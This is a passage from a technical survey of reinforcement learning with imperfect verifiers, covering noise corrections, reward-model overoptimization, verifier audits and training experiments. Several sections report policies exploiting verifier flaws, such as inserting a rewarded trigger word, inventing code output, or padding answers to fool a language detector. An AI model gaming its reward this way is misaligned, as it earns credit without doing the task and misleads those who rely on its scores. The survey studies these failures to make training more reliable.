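Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate": as long as $J>0$, noise delays learning but does not change where it ends. Their runs were too short to test the endpoint. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted on GSM8K, with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, despite many more responses per prompt. This is evidence against the idea that computation can replace accurate grades, but it does not directly test the equation, which predicts that the noisy run catches up after more updates. More responses per prompt reduce noise without changing the factor $J$ in the expected update.

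A penalty for leaving the base model changes the prediction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise then lowers the endpoint itself, assuming that each GRPO update solves its penalized problem exactly. At the endpoint, with base-model success rate $p_0$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(p)}.$$

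With $p_0=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and the verifier from the first example, repeated updates lead to a success rate of 45% if the grades are perfect and 31% if they are noisy. At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, both rates are practically 100%. Noise therefore lowers the final success rate mainly when the penalty is strong. Real training also stops after a fixed number of updates, and a run with noisy grades may still be behind at that point.

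The penalty also limits the harm when $J<0$. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the policy's success rate still falls below the base model's, because the grades push it in the wrong direction, but the penalty stops it before it reaches zero.

### Correcting the grades

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}.$$

Since the average of $\tilde r$ is $\rho_++Jr^*$, the average of $\hat r$ is $r^*$. In the example, an accepted response gets a reward $\hat r$ of $0.8/0.7=1.14$ and a rejected one gets $-0.2/0.7=-0.29$. The average reward is $0.9\cdot1.14-0.1\cdot0.29=1$ for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

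The division by $J$ multiplies the variance of the grades by $1/J^2$. The result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=p(1-p)+\frac{p\,\rho_-(1-\rho_-)+(1-p)\,\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}.$$

In the example, this is $0.09+0.31=0.40$, and false positives cause 94% of the added variance. If $J$ is 0.1, the division multiplies the noise from misgrading by 100.

With a group baseline, subtracting the group average cancels $\rho_+$, so the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. If all prompts share the same error rates, this is equivalent to taking a larger step, and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. The lasting effect is to weaken any KL penalty relative to the reward. If error rates differ between prompts, the correction also changes the prompts' relative weights. For example, if $J$ is 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.3 for geometry, uncorrected training gives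 geometry a third of its proper weight relative to arithmetic, and dividing each group's grades by its own $J$ restores the balance.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction entirely, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out. They therefore also replace the standard deviation of the grades with an estimate for the true rewards. The estimate subtracts the second term of the variance formula, which in the example takes 0.40 back to 0.09. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with one pair of error rates for all prompts:

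| Source of the grades | No correction | Corrected grades only | Corrected grades and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True grades with random flips | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| A reward model with balanced errors | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| A reward model with mostly false negatives | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The full correction did best in every row. But the first two columns show results for the same algorithm, because the standard deviation cancels the change in the grades. Those results still differ by 3.7 points in the second row, more than the full correction gained there. Variation between runs could therefore account for much of the improvement.

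Without division by the standard deviation, the gains with reward models ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. In one test with randomly flipped grades, a Llama model trained with the correction reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on perfect grades reached 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization. Corrected noisy grades contain no information that perfect grades lack, so a better balance between reward and penalty is also a plausible explanation.

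### When the error rates are wrong

Misestimating the error rates does surprisingly little harm under a group baseline. Apart from its effect on $\hat J$, an error in $\rho_+$ shifts all grades equally, and the baseline subtracts that shift. The expected gradient becomes $J/\hat J$ times the clean one, so estimating $\hat J = 0.35$ when $J = 0.7$ doubles the gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. The direction reverses only if $J$ and $\hat J$ have opposite signs. But if the ratio differs between prompts, the update also weights prompts wrongly.

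El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, to estimate $J$ within a relative error $\delta$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is enough to grade

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\log\frac4\alpha$$

responses known to be correct and as many known to be incorrect. For a 10% error with 95% confidence, this is about 1,800 of each kind at $J=0.7$ and 88,000 at $J=0.1$. They used 747 of each, which guarantees an error below 24% for one reward model and 19% for the other. Their incorrect examples were correct answers with altered numbers, so the verifier might err at a different rate on the policy's own mistakes.

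*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the unbiased formula a *backward* correction and proposes a *forward* correction that needs only the false negative rate. One such correction gives each accepted response a weight of $\rho_-$ and each rejected response a weight of $\rho_--1$. In the example, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Correct responses have an average weight of $0.9\cdot0.1-0.1\cdot0.9=0$, and incorrect ones have an average weight of $0.2\cdot0.1-0.8\cdot0.9=-0.7$. The expected update therefore again points in the right direction, with strength $J$.

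The two weights differ by exactly 1, like the original grades, so subtracting a group average would undo this correction too. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after GRPO's normalization. A small language model rechecks about 10% of the responses that the rule-based verifier rejects, to keep a running estimate of the false negative rate. With real verifiers, training with the corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training on the rule's grades. The forward version converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise. In a later experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the forward version failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Those errors depend on the question, which violates the assumption behind $J$.

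### What a finite-sample certificate can guarantee

Another approach is to leave out doubtful grades. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, use a rule that accepts a proposed update, sends it to a second verifier or discards it. They then certify, from a separate set of labelled examples, that at most a fraction $\tau$ of the admitted updates push in the wrong direction. If the rule admits a share $C$ of the examples and a fraction $R$ of those are wrong, the certificate requires

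$$C(\tau-R)\ge\sqrt{\frac{\log(3k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ examples, $k$ candidate rules and confidence $1-\delta$. This condition shows when a certificate is worth having. In their main experiment, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the target was 8%, the rule admitted 41% of updates, and 7.0% of these were wrong. With those values, one candidate rule and 95% confidence, the formula demands about 113,000 labelled examples. Even if no admitted update were wrong, it would demand about 1,900.

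The bound is loose because it ignores how rarely errors occur. A normal approximation needs about 6,700 examples but gives no strict guarantee. Certificates are therefore informative when the error rate is well below the target or labels are plentiful, but close to useless when a rule barely meets its target. In tests with several kinds of verifier noise, the certificate held in 57 of 60 runs.

Hu and colleagues require a new certificate whenever the source of the responses or the verifier changes, and they divide the permitted failure probability among all stages. Ten stages with the values above would take about 1.8 million labelled examples in total, and a developer with that many labels could train on them directly.

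Learning does not require a low share of wrong updates either. In the first example, the verifier misgrades 19% of all responses, so it would fail an 8% target, but the expected update is still correct. The certificate matters more for systematic errors, which can accumulate instead of averaging out.

### Errors the policy can seek out

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every response containing a certain phrase, and 1% of incorrect responses contain it. The false positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99. But an incorrect response with the phrase receives the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both. $J$ falls to 0.5 once half of the incorrect responses contain the phrase, and to zero once all of them do.

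The phrase may also be easier to learn than mathematics, because it is the same for every prompt while correct solutions differ, and the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is no analysis like that of Rad and colleagues for such exploitable errors, and that no one has tested the corrections of Cai or El Mansouri against them.

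### Why fitted reward models fail away from their data

Fitted reward models have a similar weakness, even if no single phrase triggers a false reward. Developers often measure a model's error on responses from the old policy, but training changes how often each response occurs. Suppose a reward model is exact except on 0.1% of the old policy's responses, whose reward it overestimates by 0.8. Its root-mean-square error on the old policy's responses is 0.025. If training makes the overestimated responses a hundred times more common, the average error rises from 0.0008 to 0.08.

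In general, let $e$ be the root-mean-square error under the old policy $\pi_0$, and let $\hat r$ be the estimated reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[|\hat r-r^*|\big]\le e\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]}.$$

The factor under the root is 1 when the policies are the same and grows with the distance between them, much like the concentrability coefficients discussed earlier. In the example, the factor is 10.8, so the bound is 0.083, close to the actual error.

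Training also favors responses with high estimates, which are disproportionately overestimated. Suppose true rewards and estimation errors are independent standard normal variables. The highest of 100 estimates is then about 3.5 on average, but that response's true reward averages only about 1.8. The highest true reward among the 100 responses averages about 2.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, on average, the amount by which a selected estimate exceeds the mean comes from true reward and error in proportion to their variances.

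Under this rule the true reward still rises with more selection, only more slowly than the estimate. An actual decline requires errors of another kind, such as rare but very large ones. Suppose the reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it scores one in 1,000 above all others although its true reward is only average. Best-of-$N$ sampling then has the following effect, with true rewards in standard deviations above the average:

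| $N$ | KL divergence from the base model | Chance of drawing a flawed response | True reward of the selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

### Overoptimization from 2022 to 2026

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they called *overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the human judges and labelled pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against them and tracked the large model's score. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the score followed

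$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They chose the first formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$. More preference data improved the score and reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean law for its effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

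Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a law for the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and a prompt makes a fraction $a$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

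$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2aM)\}}.$$

The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The best of $m$ normal variables lies only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. A KL divergence of $K$ likewise lets the policy select about the best of $e^K$ responses. Some data sets and policies come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy comparisons. The two limits balance when $K$ is about $\log(aM)$, so developers should let $K$ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

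For $a=1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each data size $M$, they took the highest true reward over all values of $N$ up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A linear fit in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms could not be distinguished in this experiment. For the larger reward models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better.

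The theorem explains the ceiling but not the decline beyond it. It assumes the reward model outputs the exact average reward given the data, so further optimization never hurts. The experiments used best-of-$N$ selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, not reinforcement learning. They also used the judge's scores to find the best $N$, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

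### Pessimism and KL regularization

*Pessimism* addresses overestimation by replacing each reward estimate with a lower bound $\underline r$ that is unlikely to exceed the true reward. If one response has an estimate of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05 and another has 0.90 with a margin of 0.30, the pessimistic learner compares 0.75 with 0.60 and chooses the first.

The benefit follows from a decomposition in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the estimated reward $\hat r$, then, leaving out the KL penalty, its shortfall against any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

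$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E_{\pi}[\,r^*-\hat r\,]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\,\hat r-r^*\,].$$

The second term, the overestimation on the responses that the learner chose, is the dangerous one. If the learner maximizes $\underline r$ instead, this term is at most zero. Only the uncertainty about $\pi$ remains, so the data need to cover only one good policy, as with the cautious method of Jia and colleagues. However, the learner then avoids good responses when the data contain little information about them.

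KL regularization also limits the damage, by penalizing distance from the base model. The formula given earlier for the best penalized policy contains the factor $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, so overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies its weight by $e^5\approx148$. A flawed response with an initial probability of one in a million stays rare, but one that starts at one in a thousand can reach 13%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is good, so it holds back rare good responses as much as rare flawed ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

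Penalizing large increases in a response's probability more strongly can give better results. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the base model's coverage and the reward model's mean squared error limit how well any method can select among sampled responses. Best-of-$N$ gets worse when $N$ is too large, but the paper's alternative does not. This alternative penalizes the average ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, the quantity in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above, instead of the ratio's average logarithm. If a response becomes a thousand times more likely, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9.

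The KL penalty can reduce the number of samples needed from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to about $1/\varepsilon$. It makes the objective curved near the best penalized policy, so a small reward error $e$ causes a loss of order $e^2/\beta$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* also proves a lower bound on the number of samples proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so weaker penalties require more data.

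Pessimism and the KL penalty work best together when the data set is fixed. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reviews the results for the usual KL penalty. Without pessimism, the $1/\varepsilon$ rate requires either data that cover all policies or a number of samples that can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.04$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 72 billion. Pessimism makes the dependence on $1/\beta$ polynomial and requires coverage of only one policy. The paper extends the $1/\varepsilon$ rate to a KL penalty with the two policies' roles reversed. The exact effect of poor coverage is less settled, because the upper and lower bounds that *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) quotes for the pessimistic method use different measures of coverage, although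 both shrink as $1/n$.

All these guarantees require a valid lower bound on the reward, which is hard to obtain for a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. But models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, which checking for disagreement would not detect.

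## Audits of verifiers and experiments with faulty rewards

The formulas for learning from wrong grades assume that a verifier's false positive and false negative rates are known. Audits measure those rates, and training experiments test how well the formulas hold for errors like those of real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The primary studies mostly support this conclusion, but some report large losses from purely random errors.

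### How often verifiers err

An *answer checker* extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules. Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on four mathematics datasets, using labels from GPT-4o that closely matched human judgments. Over 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognized only 86% of the correct responses on average, and only 78% on one difficult dataset. On general science questions, they recognized less than 60% of the correct responses.

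Checkers reject many answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and tested them on four checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases, and whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one of the two. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for training, but they show that a checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. Xin also found that one configuration accepts wrong answers if their relative error is at most 1 in 10,000, so it rejects 9,001 when the answer is 9,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

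Published error rates can also have different denominators. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas a false negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. Suppose a checker recognizes 86% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one. If half of all responses are correct, 12% of its rejections are mistaken. If a stronger model gets 80% correct, 36% are mistaken, even though the checker's false negative rate is 14% in both cases.

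The reference answer may be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 sampled problems that ask for a database query.

*Unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs, tend to err in the opposite direction, because a faulty program can pass every test written for it. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests in the programming benchmark HumanEval, which lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated search found a wrong repair that passes the tests. This figure counts tasks with at least one gap in their tests, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary wrong repair passes. Tests can also be too strict. Of the replacement tests that language models wrote, 61.9% were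 defective and rejected the correct repair.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a failed test is reliable evidence against a program, but a pass is only weak evidence for it. The method therefore ignores accepted responses and only makes rejected ones less likely. When no accurate reward was available, it achieved higher pass@k than other methods on code, logic and mathematics.

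Model judges (language models that grade responses) mostly lean toward accepting. The table gives rates that Gupta and Joshi collect, and Youden's index calculated from those rates.

| Verifier | Material | False positives | False negatives | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially altered ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
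| Weak judge | Medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge | Science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Unlike the other verifiers, the reward model does not lean toward accepting answers, though altered answers may be easier to reject than a model's natural mistakes. Policies can also learn to exploit a judge during training, so a low error rate on ordinary responses can greatly overstate the judge's reliability as a reward.

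### Why error rates change during training

The share of rewards that go to wrong responses falls as the policy improves, even if the verifier's error rates stay constant. In the earlier example, two thirds of the rewards went to wrong responses when the policy was right 10% of the time. With the same verifier, only 5% do when the policy is right 80% of the time.

The error rates also change as models become stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take forms that simple rules miss. Huang and colleagues found that one checker recognized a smaller share of correct responses from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Stronger models' mistakes can also be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong responses to rejecting 17% as the model writing them became stronger. The judge also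 rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

These comparisons are between different models rather than stages of one training run, so Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that the same drift occurs in checkers with reference answers. Training also selects for whatever the verifier accepts, as in the earlier example of a rewarded phrase, and comparing fixed models can't reveal that effect.

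### Correlated errors within a group

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. These often share a format, so a checker that misreads a fraction in one response may misread it in the others. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between the checker's errors on two responses in the same group was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56).

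The cost follows from the variance of an average. For $m$ gradings whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $r$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\,r\big].$$

The bracketed term is the *design effect*, a term from survey sampling. Dividing $m$ by it gives the number of independent gradings that would be as informative about the average error. With $m=8$ and $r=0.53$, the design effect is 4.71, so eight gradings are as informative as about 1.7 independent ones. Larger groups barely help, because 64 gradings are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of gradings is equivalent to more than $1/0.53$.

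Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose that the checker never errs on half of the prompts and errs on half of the responses to the others. Even if errors are independent within each prompt, they have a correlation of 1/3 when pooled over all prompts. Xin doesn't separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same prompt, and so doesn't claim to refute the independence that the correction formulas assume. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for square roots, which suggests that format plays a part. Xin also identified errors using the verdicts of rule-based checkers with reference answers, rather than human labels, so mistakes in those verdicts affect the estimate.

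The figure of 1.7 also doesn't mean that the policy learns only as much from a group as it would from 1.7 responses. If a checker rejects all eight responses, including correct ones, all advantages are zero, so the group provides no signal but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. When Xin recomputed the advantages under four rule-based checkers, the sign of an advantage differed between any two of them in at most 0.83% of groups. Correlated rejections therefore probably do harm usually by removing signal, not by reversing it.

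### Random flips and missed answers

Rad and colleagues' flip experiments varied the overall error rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also varied which grades flip together. The study used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, from MBPP, another programming benchmark. The reward was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty if the code block was missing. The table gives the best score on 90 other problems at a flip rate of 10%.

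| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, clean tests | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Every result in the group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test, for all responses in the group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests of one response | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Nothing, each result flips on its own | 85.4% | 87.5% |

The untrained models scored 48.7% and 60.9%, so training raised scores substantially in every run. Errors that affected the whole group did less harm than errors on single responses, though most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

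The way GRPO computes advantages is a plausible reason. Flipping a whole group's rewards reverses every advantage, so at a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, or 80% of it at $p=0.1$. A group in which every response fails still has equal rewards after the flip, so it still contributes nothing. If the program instead flips each reward independently, the chance that at least one of eight failures is marked as a success is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. When exactly one is, GRPO gives this wrong response an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. A group that should contribute nothing, as can happen on hard prompts, then adds strong noise to the update.

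With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20% and lost about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that 20% noise is safe. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped all rewards on a fraction of the questions and trained with PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, against 75.85% without flips. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts for a Youden's index of zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the index averages 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also report that flipping rewards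 independently lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

False positives lowered scores more than false negatives in another experiment with random errors. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean grades. It averaged 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives, over three runs each. The gap is small, but it has the same direction as in the experiment by Rad and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates, but they show that swapping the two rates in their whole-group design leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged, so their experiment can't determine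 which type of error is more harmful.

Naturally occurring false negatives also measurably lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker, then repeated the training with a small language model rechecking every answer the checker rejected. With the recheck, the best checkpoint's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Further training did not close the gap. *TinyV* used a similar recheck and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points.

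Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's score peaked early at 70.4% and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. These were single runs, and they don't show which of the judge's errors caused the decline. Errors that the policy learns to trigger can produce this pattern, but random flips can't as long as Youden's index is positive.

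### When errors delay, stall or collapse training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, injected such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the researchers could generate unlimited problems and always know the true answer. Each run had 500 updates, each using 64 problems with four responses per problem. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

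| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
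| Accepts every response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. OLMo kept its correct answers but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

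Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates. Almost every response then received the same reward, and learning stalled.

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from what the model writes along with each word. Responses with "Certainly" still contained ordinary arithmetic. Responses with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this association by the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$,

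$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage under perfect grading. It is positive if these responses are more often correct than the others in their groups. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four cases show how the conditional advantage and the initial frequency combine:

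| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative value led to collapse, because training reinforced the failures that came with it. A rarer phrase with nearly the same value did almost no harm, because training on correct answers made it disappear before the false rewards could have much effect. Phrases with positive values spread along with correct answers until rewards no longer distinguished right from wrong.

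Error rates measured before training can't predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value, its initial false positive rate was lower than when it accepted them on both sides, but training ended worse. Youden's index for the whole verifier doesn't predict them either. In the "python" experiment, the verifier never rejected a correct answer, so the index was never negative, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. The index predicts the direction of training only when misgrading is random.

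The damage also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the same error had no effect. The base models did not exploit the error when "python" earned a false reward only half the time. Answering correctly was then the better strategy, since a correct answer always earned the reward.

The main patterns recurred with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the task is simple and the triggers are artificial, so the experiments show that these patterns can occur but do not measure how often they occur with real verifiers.

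When the perfect verifier was used once every ten updates, training that had stalled was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second update. Training may need some source of correct grades. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. In the paper's experiments, adding feedback from separate audits of correctness reduced these errors and increased correct responses.

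### Leaky unit tests

Real unit tests also have systematic false positives, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this harms training and specified the main analyses in advance. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original MBPP tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The two sets were otherwise the same. Each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks, with five seeds and 400 updates of GRPO without a KL penalty.

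The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks graded with the larger test sets, models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. If anything, the grading should have favoured these models, since they were trained on tests of the same kind. The gap also stayed within the margin for two more model families, of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters.

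Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test sets rejected and judged 47.6% of them to be truly wrong, so overly strict new tests do not account for all of the extra reward. The share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs. These findings suggest that the faulty programs were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass rather than a strategy the policy had learned.

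The result plausibly differs from that of the "python" experiment because a word that earns a reward on every problem is easy to learn, as noted earlier, while a gap in one task's tests rewards a mistake specific to that task. Correct programs usually earned the reward too, so training gave mistakes no advantage. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn shortcuts that work across tasks, and Zhang limits the claims to 400 updates at this scale.

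An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would tend to receive more false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The rank correlation between this count and the false rewards later given on each task was 0.80.

### Training on a model's own wrong answers

A wrong answer key both rejects the correct answer and rewards a particular wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made entirely of the model's own wrong answers. They reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of that reached by training on correct answers.

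Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems have several valid answers, and for others the original checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer. After they removed 16.4% of the data, 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers remained. Models trained on these answers scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than models trained on correct answers, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

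Even so, the model trained only on wrong answers did better than the base model on single attempts. Youden's index is negative on every one of these problems, so the theory would predict decline. In a control experiment, Zhu and Kang rewarded another model for putting any answer in the required box, and it did at least as well. Both models probably improved by learning the answer format, which is the same for every problem, while the wrong answers differ from one problem to the next. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers fell up to 6.1% below the base model, so it had lost some ability to find correct solutions. Training with an answer key of random numbers, which the model almost never matches, pushed accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the base model.

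With half of the labels wrong, five alternatives to GRPO, including the forward correction mentioned earlier, did about as well as GRPO and ended more than 3% below training on clean labels. Ordinary human errors also reduced accuracy. For five base models, training on the original database-query problems gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected version.

### Random rewards that raised scores

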